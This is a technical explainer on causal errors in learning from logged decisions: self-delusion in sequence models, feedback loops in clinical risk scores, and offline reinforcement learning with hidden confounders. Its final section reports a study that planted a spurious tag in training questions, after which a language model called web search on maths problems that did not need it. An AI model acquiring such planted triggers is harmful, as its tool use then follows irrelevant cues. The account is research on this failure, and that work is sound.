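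In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and the model learns from records of the boxes opened and what was inside. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens each box with probability 1/2. In every record, the opened box held the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is still 1/2.

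### Conditioning and intervening

Let h be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. If an expert who knew h took the action, the probability of h afterwards follows from Bayes' rule:

P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) · P(a | h) · P(o | h, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one computes the right-hand side for every possible h and scales the results so that they add up to 1. This is conditioning on the action. The factor P(a | h) is the probability that an expert would take action a if h were true, and it is what makes an expert's choice informative. If the agent chose a without knowing h, the choice carries no information about h, and the factor has to go:

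P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) · P(o | h, a)

Treating the action as an intervention removes the arrow from h to a in the causal graph. The agent still learns from the result of its action, but not from having chosen it.

Suppose that either left or right is the good option, with equal odds, and that experts choose correctly 95% of the time. A trial fails 10% of the time on the good option and 90% of the time on the bad one. The agent chooses left, and the trial fails:

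| | Left is good | Right is good |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand, P(h) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert would choose left, P(a \| h) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Left would fail, P(o \| h, a) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product of all three | 0.0475 | 0.0225 |
| Product without P(a \| h) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The conditioning agent assigns left a probability of 0.0475 / 0.07, or 68%. The correct figure is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. If an expert had made the choice, 68% would have been right, so the answer depends on who acted as well as on the history.

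Further failures make the conditioning agent more confident that left is good. Each failure on the left divides the odds in favour of left by 9, but each choice of left multiplies them by 19. If the agent chooses left and fails three times in a row, that confidence is 68% after the first failure, 82% after the second and 90% after the third.

Ortega and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulated game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. The researchers ran each kind of agent three times, for 20 rounds each time. By the last five rounds, all three intervening agents were playing the best machine almost every time. Only one of the conditioning agents found the best machine. Another played the same poor machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it paid out only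 five times. Three runs are only an illustration, but a conditioning agent can get stuck this way because each time it plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 6, while a round without a payout divides those odds only by 3.

Engineers can cause a similar error by asking a sequence model for the actions typical of histories that ended well. In the restart example, 410 of the 600 services that recovered had mild incidents. If nobody recorded severity, a model told to assume recovery would in effect raise the probability of a mild incident from 50% to 68%. It would then restart 58% of services instead of 50%, because operators mostly restarted the mild cases. But assuming that a service will recover doesn't make its incident milder, and restarts lower the recovery rate.

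A language model's actions are the words it produces. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. People who write about a menu have usually seen it, so a model trained on their text learns to treat such statements as evidence of what is on the menu. It mistakenly treats its own statement the same way.

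### Training an agent to discount its own choices

An agent with a causal model of the task can apply the second formula directly. It can also use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a value of h at random from its current beliefs and doing what an expert would do if that value were true. A network trained only to predict sequences has no separate P(a | h) to leave out, so Ortega and colleagues change the training instead.

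Each practice run starts with a randomly drawn h, which the expert sees and the agent does not. The agent predicts the expert's action, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the agent's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Ortega and colleagues call this a counterfactual teaching signal, because the expert's action never takes place or enters the history. The agent also predicts the result of its own action, and the actual result provides a factual teaching signal.

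This works because the training histories contain choices the agent made without knowing h. In the practice runs where the agent chose left and failed, right is the good option 90% of the time, so the expert names right in 86% of them. To predict the expert well, the agent has to learn from the failure without treating its own choice as evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough agent trained to minimize these penalties learns the action probabilities that follow from treating its past actions as interventions.

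The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger is less useful when the learner can already predict the expert perfectly. When there is a hidden confounder, the learner needs the expert's answers no matter how good it is or how much data it has.

Recordings can't replace the expert here. If the agent chooses the right-hand option where the recorded expert chose the left, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with the right-hand option doesn't help, because the good option may be different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem even for a dataset that contains every possible sequence, and argued that solving it requires assumptions about the hidden factor.

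Recordings can still supply much of the training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that a model can learn the structure of a task from them, such as the rules of a game, and that learning this structure takes the most data. A shorter period of training on the right distribution can then remove the delusion.

The problem disappears if there is no hidden confounder. An agent that sees h has nothing to infer from its own choice, so conditioning and intervening lead to the same predictions. The error is also smaller, and matters less, when the results of actions are very informative about h. Suppose trials in the left-right example failed 1% of the time on the good option and 99% of the time on the bad one. After one failure on left, the conditioning agent would still put the probability that left is the good option at 16% instead of 1%, but it would switch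 to right about 80% of the time.

### When a system's actions enter the next training set

Ortega and colleagues also describe how, if a language model's text ends up on the web and a later model learns from it, the later model will confirm the first one's biases. A similar loop can occur through an agent's stored memory. In operations and medicine, the loop often works in the opposite direction and makes a danger sign look harmless.

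Suppose 40% of servers that show a certain warning fail within a day, compared with 5% of other servers. An agent trained on this log moves work off every server with the warning, and only 2% of them now fail. In the new log, servers with the warning fail less often than those without it. If engineers train a successor on the new log alone, it will leave these servers as they are, and 40% of them will fail again. A third model, trained on those failures, will learn that the warning is dangerous, and the cycle will repeat.

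*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. Doctors learn from a risk score that a drug makes emergency admissions more likely, so they take patients off it. If analysts then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the new score will underestimate the drug's danger.

The paper models analysts repeating this kind of update, each time using only the latest data. If a higher score prompts more treatment and treatment lowers risk, then the higher the current score, the lower the next one. When people respond strongly to the score, it can end up alternating between two values, as in the server example. When they respond more weakly, it can settle on one value. For instance, suppose the untreated risk is 40% and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to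 lower the actual risk by half a point. Successive scores are then 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, and they approach about 27%. That final score is accurate as long as people keep acting on it, but it measures the risk after the treatment it prompts. Someone who mistook it for the untreated risk, which is still 40%, might stop the treatment.

### Performative and self-fulfilling predictions

These scores are performative predictions, which means they influence the data they are meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues describe this influence with a distribution map, which assigns to each model the data that would arise if people used it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that its own use would produce.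 Both definitions concern only the accuracy of the predictions, not whether the outcomes are good.

A prediction is self-negating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely, as with the server warning, and self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the outcome more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical self-fulfilling case involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data would not show it.

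The 0% prediction is correct for patients whom the hospital refuses to treat. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always achievable, no matter how they influence the data, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

van Amsterdam and colleagues separate the two issues formally. They measure how well a model ranks patients by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. A model is self-fulfilling by their definition if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. A model can be both after a single deployment, without any retraining, as in their radiotherapy example. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful models gained more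 than 0.1 in AUC.

A change in AUC can reflect harm or benefit, depending on the previous treatment policy. In the radiotherapy example, where everyone used to get the treatment, the rise in AUC reflects harm. If nobody used to get a treatment and the model selects high-risk patients for it, a fall in AUC means the treatment is helping them. A hospital that withdrew that model because its AUC fell would lose a useful tool.

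### Can retraining recover the original signal?

Under some conditions it can. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for a case x has a part s(x) that doesn't depend on the model and a part proportional to the model's current prediction f(x):

E[Y | X = x] = s(x) + β · f(x)

For a video platform, Y could be the time a visitor spends watching a video, and s(x) could reflect its quality. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer, so β is positive. If β is 1 or more, plain retraining pushes the predictions up without limit. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, so that each retraining gives

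f_new(x) = (s(x) + β · f_old(x)) / (1 + δ)

The prediction settles at s(x) / (1 + δ − β) if the size of β is less than 1 + δ. With β = 2 and δ = 4, for example, videos with s(x) of 6 and 3 minutes get predictions of 2 and 1 minutes, which are wrong but still rank the videos correctly. A large enough penalty makes the predictions settle in the right order however strong the feedback is.

Hardt's formulas also cover feedback that varies between cases, which can change the order. With the same penalty, a 6-minute video that promotion doesn't affect settles at 1.2, while a 3-minute video with β = 3 settles at 1.5 and overtakes it. Feedback is bound to vary when an agent treats only the cases it flags. Hardt also shows that two successive retrainings are enough to calculate β and recover s(x), provided that β and s(x) don't change between them.

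### How large the distortion can be

Most of the numbers come from simulations. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes one that used data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classified. Using one model can also affect the data used to build another. When the researchers simulated using a kidney-injury model before building a new model to predict deaths, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

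Even a model that nobody retrains can appear to get worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors who respond to a model's alerts with effective treatment. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the measured share of alerts followed by the predicted outcome was about 65% too low, although the model was as good as before. Their correction adds back the outcomes that the model helped to prevent. If a model flags 20% of patients, 10% of the flagged patients deteriorate, and using the model has lowered the overall rate of deterioration by 4 percentage points, the corrected share is 10% + 4% / 0.20 = 30%. The correction requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. Adding treatment as an input to the predictive model can make things worse, because treatment often appears to raise the risk.

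In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) present the fourth version of SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the next year. They trained it on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Throughout that period, family doctors could see the previous version's scores and use them to plan care. If a doctor prevented an admission because of a high score, the records show a patient with the same risk factors who stayed out of hospital. The new version predicted admissions better than the old one on held-out records, but the old scores could have influenced those records too. This influence is hard to estimate because nearly everyone in Scotland had a score, and a comparison would need a group whose doctors did not see it.

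## What goes wrong when reinforcement learning uses logs that leave out a cause?

Unlike behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning takes into account how decisions turned out. It scores the result of each step with a number, called the reward, and trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. The learner usually tries actions and observes what happens, but in a hospital or a data centre this can be too slow or too dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards. Researchers call the policy that took the logged actions, whether human or automatic, the behaviour policy.

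Many of these methods estimate a value Q(x, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in the recorded situation x and choosing well from then on. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(x, a) = E[r + γ · max_a′ Q(x′, a′) | x, a]

Here r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side from logged steps, moves the guess towards the result and repeats. The resulting policy picks the action with the highest value in each situation.

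The average in the equation covers steps in which the behaviour policy chose a, but an agent that sets the action itself needs the average under do(a). The two are the same if x includes everything that influenced both the logged actions and their results. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that most of the reinforcement learning literature does not consider hidden confounders, which are influences of this kind missing from x. Assuming there are none is reasonable when a learner gathers its own data, because its actions depend only on what it observes. But logs often come from a person or machine that observed more than the learner does. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of robots that record data in a controlled setting with better sensors than the robot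 that later learns from it.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half the patients with some illness are severe cases. Doctors can tell at the bedside, but they don't record it. They treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. For 2,000 patients, the results are:

| | Treated | Survived | Not treated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (1,000) | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
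| Mild (1,000) | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All (2,000) | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

The log contains only the bottom row, in which survival is 21.5 percentage points lower with treatment. But treatment helps both groups. If everyone received it, 77.5% would survive, which is 12.5 points more than the 65% who would survive if nobody did.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference as two averages over a hidden variable u, which here is severity:

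E[Y | x, a] = Σ_u E[Y | x, a, u] · P(u | x, a)

E[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ_u E[Y | x, a, u] · P(u | x)

A learner can compute only the top expression from the log. As in the restart example, the two expressions differ only in their weights. Severe cases make up 90% of treated patients, so the estimate from the log is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.635. They make up 50% of all patients, so the correct value is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.775.

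A policy trained on this log would treat nobody. Its estimated survival rate would be 85%, but only 65% of patients would actually survive, compared with 74.25% under the doctors. A clone of the doctors that couldn't see severity would treat a random half of the patients, and 71.25% would survive. The clone would lose the benefit of the doctors' knowledge, but reinforcement learning would also count the effect of that knowledge as evidence against the treatment.

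### The AI Clinician

Doctors face a real version of this choice when they treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors give them fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the right balance is still disputed. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system that recommends doses of both.

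The system learned from 17,083 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a database of admissions to Boston hospitals between 2001 and 2012. Its designers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) adds that an algorithm then estimated which of 25 treatment options would reduce deaths most in each state. This grouping can hide a confounder. If two patients share a state but differ in a measurement that the doctors saw, the algorithm can't account for the difference, even if the measurement is in the database.

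The 2018 paper's title stated that the system learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis, and critics published a reply whose title turned that statement into a question. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail about the method and explains that the work connected two very different research communities.

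A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that reinforcement learning models assume there is no unmeasured confounding, which is rarely true. Doctors act partly on an overall impression of the patient that never reaches the record. The review advises treating most of the models' outputs as hypotheses. Records also include cases where doctors stopped treating a dying patient and switched to comfort care. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) cites *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) for the warning that a policy may copy these withdrawals of treatment and give unsafe advice. *Trajectory Inspection* proposes that clinicians help design reinforcement learning studies.

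Testing such a policy on the same kind of records can repeat the error. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes how Raghu and colleagues evaluated a similar sepsis policy by plotting mortality against the gap between the policy's doses and the doctors'. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed. In the dosing example, the same test would make treating nobody look best, because the untreated patients, whose care matched that policy, had an 85% survival rate, compared with 63.5% for the rest. Off-policy evaluation, which uses one policy's logs to estimate how another would perform, needs the same assumption about hidden causes as the training did.

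*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) later added confidence bounds to the recommendations as a safeguard. Ordinary bounds reflect how much data there is, so they can be narrow around a biased estimate. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* built an interface for the AI Clinician to study whether clinicians accept its recommendations. The prescribing experiment used 24 patient scenarios. Such studies can show whether doctors change their prescriptions, but not whether more patients survive.

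### Why pessimism does not remove the bias

The standard defence against overconfidence in offline reinforcement learning addresses rare actions, not missing causes. When an action is rare in the log, its estimated value is unreliable and may be far too high. A learner that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated actions, and it can't discover the mistake by trying them. Pessimistic methods therefore lower the estimates for actions with little data.

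A widely used example is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It adds a penalty to the training objective. For a task with a single decision, minimizing that objective gives

Q(x, a) = r̄(x, a) − α · [μ(a | x) / π_β(a | x) − 1]

Here r̄ is the average logged reward, π_β is how often the behaviour policy chose the action, μ is the share of the penalty applied to that action, and α is the penalty's strength. Suppose there are two actions and μ is 0.5 for each. If one of them appears in only 1% of logged cases, the bracketed term is 0.5 / 0.01 − 1 = 49, and the estimate for that action falls steeply.

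In the dosing example, doctors treated exactly half the patients, so the bracket is zero for both actions and the estimates stay at 63.5% and 85%. A common version of CQL puts more of the penalty on the action with the higher current estimate. This narrows the gap, but the extra penalty shrinks as the estimates approach each other, so it never reverses their order. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the data anchor the values of actions that are common in the log. This is normally an advantage, but here the data anchor those values to the wrong numbers.

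Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, a policy's estimated value will, with high probability, not exceed its true value. They assume that the logged rewards are samples of what the agent would receive for the same action, so α only has to correct for sampling error. The required α shrinks as the data grow, and with unlimited data any positive value is enough. In the dosing example, a tiny α would leave the estimate for treating nobody near 85%, about 20 points too high. Juliani and colleagues call hidden confounding orthogonal to the coverage problem that CQL addresses, so solving one does not solve the other.

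### When a good result was luck

Some methods replace value estimates with a model that predicts the next action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. An engineer then asks for a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. Decision Transformer is the best-known example. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail when chance affects the results, even if the log leaves out no cause.

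In the paper's example, an agent has three options, and a random policy has tried each equally often. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a gamble that also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. Among the attempts that paid 1, two-thirds took the safe option and one-third took the first gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average result is 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 = −0.17. More data would not help, because the gamble would still make up a third of the attempts that paid 1.

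Both the action and luck affect the return, so it is a collider. Selecting attempts by their return makes the gamble appear to always win. This is related to the earlier error of telling a model to assume recovery, but here the misleading factor is chance after the action rather than a hidden fact before it.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, trains the policy on the average return of similar attempts instead of each attempt's own return. One neural network sorts the recorded attempts into groups, and a second is trained to predict from the group labels what the environment will do next. Training penalizes labels that help with this prediction, which removes information about luck from them. Winning and losing gambles therefore end up in the same group, with an average return of −2.5, and gambling no longer looks attractive.

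In the gambling task, ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0, while the best result from asking for a return directly was −0.02. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, ESPER scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 from asking for a return directly. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

CQL also scored 1.0 in the gambling task, because value estimates already average over luck. But neither approach would correct the dosing example, where the average return of treated patients is 63.5% no matter how many patients are included.

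### Recovering the effect from proxies

A log that omits a cause may still contain information about it. Suppose a laboratory tests blood taken before the treatment decision, but the result arrives afterwards. The result is positive for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for the result as if it were severity is not enough, because the backdoor formula from the restart example would then give survival rates of 66% with treatment and 82% without, and treatment would still look harmful.

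Proximal causal inference makes better use of such a proxy. It looks for a function h(w, a) of the test result w and the action whose average among severe cases equals their survival rate, and likewise among mild cases. For treatment, this requires

0.8 · h(positive) + 0.2 · h(negative) = 0.60

0.2 · h(positive) + 0.8 · h(negative) = 0.95

The solution is about 0.48 for a positive result and 1.07 for a negative one. The second value can exceed 1 because neither is a survival rate. Half of all patients test positive, so the correct answer is the average of the two, 0.775. The same calculation for no treatment gives 0.65.

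The analyst can't write down these equations because the log doesn't contain survival rates by severity, but a second proxy provides equations that the analyst can write down. Suppose z is a reading from the day before that is related to severity but has no separate influence on survival or the blood test. The mix of severe and mild cases differs between treated patients with a high reading and those with a low one. Among treated patients with each value of z, the average of h must equal the survival rate in the log. This gives two equations with the same solution as the original ones.

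Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, extend this idea to long sequences of decisions and to actions that can take any value, such as doses. Their second proxy is the previous observation and action, which logs usually contain. For the other, which must be related to the hidden state but unaffected by the action, they suggest information that arrives only after treatment, or the choice of doctor or hospital. The proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden state. For example, if the blood test were positive equally often in both groups, the equations above would have no solution.

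The researchers report good results in simulations. They also apply the method to a survey, the German Family Panel, to look for ways to improve long-term relationship satisfaction. Nobody knows the true effects, so the survey can't confirm the resulting advice. In da Costa Cunha and colleagues' tests with simulated confounding, a simpler method that adjusts for proxies earned 65% more reward.

### Planning for the worst case

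If there are no suitable proxies, a learner can still calculate how bad an action could be. The log shows how an action turned out when the behaviour policy chose it. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume the worst about all the other cases:

Q_low(x, a) = P(a | x) · (r̄ + γ · E[max_a′ Q_low(x′, a′)]) + (1 − P(a | x)) · (r_min + γ · min_x′ max_a′ Q_low(x′, a′))

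The first part of the bound is the ordinary Bellman estimate, weighted by how often the behaviour policy took the action. The second part assumes the lowest possible reward, r_min, followed by the worst possible next state. The bound never exceeds the true value of acting optimally, as long as rewards have known limits and the hidden factor is drawn independently at each step. A lasting hidden trait, such as a patient's genes, would violate the second condition.

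For the dosing example, the lower bound on survival is 0.5 × 0.635 + 0.5 × 0 = 31.75% with treatment and 42.5% without. Replacing the worst outcome with the best gives upper bounds of 81.75% and 92.5%. Each range contains the true survival rate, which is 77.5% with treatment and 65% without. But a learner that picks the action with the higher lower bound will still treat nobody. At least 42.5% of patients will survive, as the bound guarantees, but more would survive with treatment. For a single decision, ranges calculated this way always overlap, so they can't show that one action is better than another. Narrower ranges require a limit on how strong the hidden cause could be, which is the subject of sensitivity analysis.

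The method performed much better in video games. The researchers built it into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, and tested the result, Causal-DQN, on 12 Atari games. It learned from recordings of a skilled program that had seen the full screen, but parts of the screen were covered in the recordings. In Pong, the skilled program aimed for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so a learner that couldn't see the opponent would overestimate how well centre shots worked. Causal-DQN won at Pong with a score of 21.0, while an ordinary DQN trained on the same data scored −20.8. Across the 12 games, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 times the skilled program's score, and the ordinary DQN averaged 0.10 times.

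The games suited the method in some ways. The masked areas contained information that a player can do without. The lower bound also rises with P(a | x), so the learner favours the recorded player's most frequent actions, which helps when that player is an expert. The three main baselines were all versions of DQN, so the comparison with them doesn't show how well a clone of the expert would have played. Training stopped after a million steps, although a DQN that played the masked games itself began to improve after about three million.

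### Using a confounded log as a hint

A log that is too unreliable to determine a policy can still speed up learning by trial and error. In reward shaping, the learner receives a bonus for moving to a situation that looks promising. If φ(x) is the estimated promise of a situation, called its potential, each step's reward becomes

r′ = r + φ(x′) − φ(x)

Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final potential is zero, the total bonus is −φ(x₁), which depends only on the starting situation. Shaping therefore cannot change which policy is best, although a poor choice of potential can slow learning.

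Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, give an example in which logs produce the wrong potentials. A robot walks down a hallway in small or big steps, and when it is unstable, the right step depends on something only the demonstrator can see. The true value of the starting position is 5.0 if the robot is unstable and 5.5 if it is stable, so the robot should receive a bonus of 0.5 for regaining its balance. In a skilled demonstrator's log, both values appear to be 10, so the robot would receive no bonus. In an incompetent demonstrator's log, the values appear to be −23 if the robot is unstable and −42 if it is stable, so it would receive a penalty of 19 for regaining its balance.

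Their remedy is to use an upper bound on each situation's value as its potential. The calculation resembles the one for Causal-DQN, but it assumes the best about actions the demonstrator did not take. With several logs, the method uses the lowest upper bound for each situation. The researchers prove a tighter limit on the reward a learner loses during learning with these potentials than without shaping. The learner still has to try actions in the real environment or an accurate simulator, so the method is of little use to a hospital that can't experiment.

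Juliani and colleagues adapted the idea to simulated robots and ran 18 tests in which the learner lacked some of the sensor readings available to the recorded robots. With the new potentials, the learner scored on average 1.29 times as much as one without shaping. With potentials from CQL, which ignores the confounding, it scored 0.85 times as much, so it did worse than it would have without the log. For a one-legged robot that couldn't sense its thigh angle, the scores were 2,762 with the new potentials, 1,096 with CQL's and 1,450 without shaping, though results varied widely between runs.

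A learner with memory and no shaping had an even higher average, 1.93, but its median was only 0.89, compared with 1.09 for the new method. Memory helped greatly in a few tests. For example, it raised the running robot HalfCheetah's score from 896 to 7,939 when the robot could not sense its forward speed. But on the more complex robots, the learner with memory usually did much worse than the one without it. Shaping did not help in every test either, such as when the one-legged robot lost all four readings of its body and joint angles.

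### Combining records from different sites

The remedies above assume that the agent will work in the same environment that produced the log. A hospital that uses another hospital's records also has to allow for differences between the two hospitals. Suppose that at both hospitals a treatment saves 80% of patients with good kidney function and 50% of those with poor function. If 20% of patients have poor function at the first hospital and 70% at the second, 74% of treated patients will survive at the first but only 59% at the second.

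Liao and colleagues combine records from two sites when neither matches the target. One source has the right relationship between action, side measurement and outcome, such as survival by kidney function. The other has the right distribution of the side measurement. Without hidden confounding, the expected outcome at the target is

E*[Y | x, a] = E₂[ E₁[Y | x, a, W] | x ]

The inner average comes from the first source and the outer average from the second, and W is the side measurement. This version applies when the action does not affect W.

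A hidden confounder biases the inner average. The method corrects this bias with instruments, which here are recorded variables that influence the action or the side measurement but are unrelated to the hidden cause. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest across the estimates that the data still allow. This pessimism is useful again because the instruments have corrected for the confounding, and the remaining error is mostly sampling error.

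In a simulation with known true effects, the error in the estimated effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. Leaving out any part of the method produced an error that more data did not remove:

| Method | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Both sources, with instruments | 0.085 and still falling |
| First source only, with instruments | about 0.24 |
| Both sources, without instruments | about 0.30 |
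| All records pooled, with no adjustment | about 0.31 |
| Second source only, with instruments | about 0.37 |

Liao and colleagues also simulated sequences of decisions. The full method's shortfall from the best possible policy dropped from 0.119 to 0.005 as the data grew, while pooling all the records left a shortfall of about 0.44. Longer sequences barely affected the full method but made the unadjusted methods worse, because their estimate for each step includes the biased values of later steps. Liao and colleagues built the simulation to satisfy the method's assumptions. With real records, an analyst would have to know which relationships the sites share and which recorded variables are unrelated to the hidden cause.

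## Do language-model agents pick up misleading cues from training and memory?

A language-model agent works through text and can learn from experience in ways that the policies in the last section could not. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools, such as a search engine, and it can keep notes on past tasks to consult later. In both cases, it may link an action to something that merely coincided with it.

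### A tag that triggers a search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted a misleading cue in the training questions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that could use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from Python. In each experiment, the researchers added the same short text to every question of one kind and none of the other. In one case, they added a source line naming a web index to every factual question. The line perfectly predicted which tool would usually help, but it didn't affect whether a question needed a search.

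The researchers then asked the trained model each test question twice, once with the tag and once without. Their measure is the difference in how often the model calls the tool:

ΔTool = π(T | x, tag) − π(T | x)

Here x is the question, T is the tool, and π is the observed call rate. Because the researchers set the tag themselves, this is the effect of an intervention, like switching the brake light on and off while watching the driver.

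The model did not need to search to solve maths problems, but the web-index line raised its search rate from 2.7% to 22.6% on problems like those in training, and from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K, a separate set of school maths problems. The GSM8K increase of 39.2 percentage points was the largest in the study. An instruction to put the final answer between special tags raised the rates on the two sets by 21.7 and 9.5 points, and the word "reference" in brackets raised them by 7.7 and 20.1 points. In models trained on the same questions without any tag, these texts raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

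Tags that resemble code had little effect. The researchers attached them to all the maths problems in training, then added them to factual questions to see whether the model would call Python unnecessarily. The largest increase in Python calls was 5.2 points, from a line that normally opens a Python script. But a model trained without that line still showed an increase of 4.1 points.

### Does competence make the difference?

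Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. They propose that the model links a tag to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well.

The training method makes this plausible. The model attempts each question eight times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If searching helps with factual questions, training makes the model search more often. All eight attempts contain the tag, so comparing them can't teach the model to search because of the question rather than the tag. If Python calls don't improve the results on maths problems, training doesn't make them more likely, and the model forms no new habit that the tag could trigger.

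The tags' meaning could also explain the contrast, so the researchers swapped them. They put the code-like tags on factual questions and the search-like tags on maths problems. These are the ranges of increases in unneeded calls across all the tags and test sets:

| Tagged questions in training | Search-like tags | Code-like tags |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy rose) | 7.7 to 39.2 more searches per 100 questions | 0.0 to 3.5 more searches |
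| Maths (accuracy stayed flat) | −1.2 to 2.2 more Python calls | −0.3 to 5.2 more Python calls |

Of the four combinations, only the search-like tag paired with the task that the model learned had a clear effect. The search-like tag had no effect when paired with maths problems, and a code-like tag had little effect even when paired with the learned task. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence at a task makes a shortcut possible, and that the shortcut is much stronger when the tag's meaning matches the task.

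A comparison of two tasks is weak evidence for the claim about competence. Factual questions and maths problems also call for different tools, and the model may need one more than the other. It answered about 90% of the GSM8K problems correctly before this training, so it may have had little use for Python. A better test would keep the task and tag the same and measure the effect as the model improves, or continue the maths training until accuracy rises. The study also used only one model, 30 training steps and one run per condition.

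The effect of meaning suggests that what the model learned earlier plays a part. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, argue that language models absorb associations between events from their initial training text, and that these associations distort later reasoning. For example, a mention of lung cancer can bias an answer towards smoking, regardless of the question's logic. Before the tool training, Yang and colleagues' model hardly searched more when it saw a tag, so earlier associations weren't enough by themselves, but they may have made the link between the tag and searching easier to learn.

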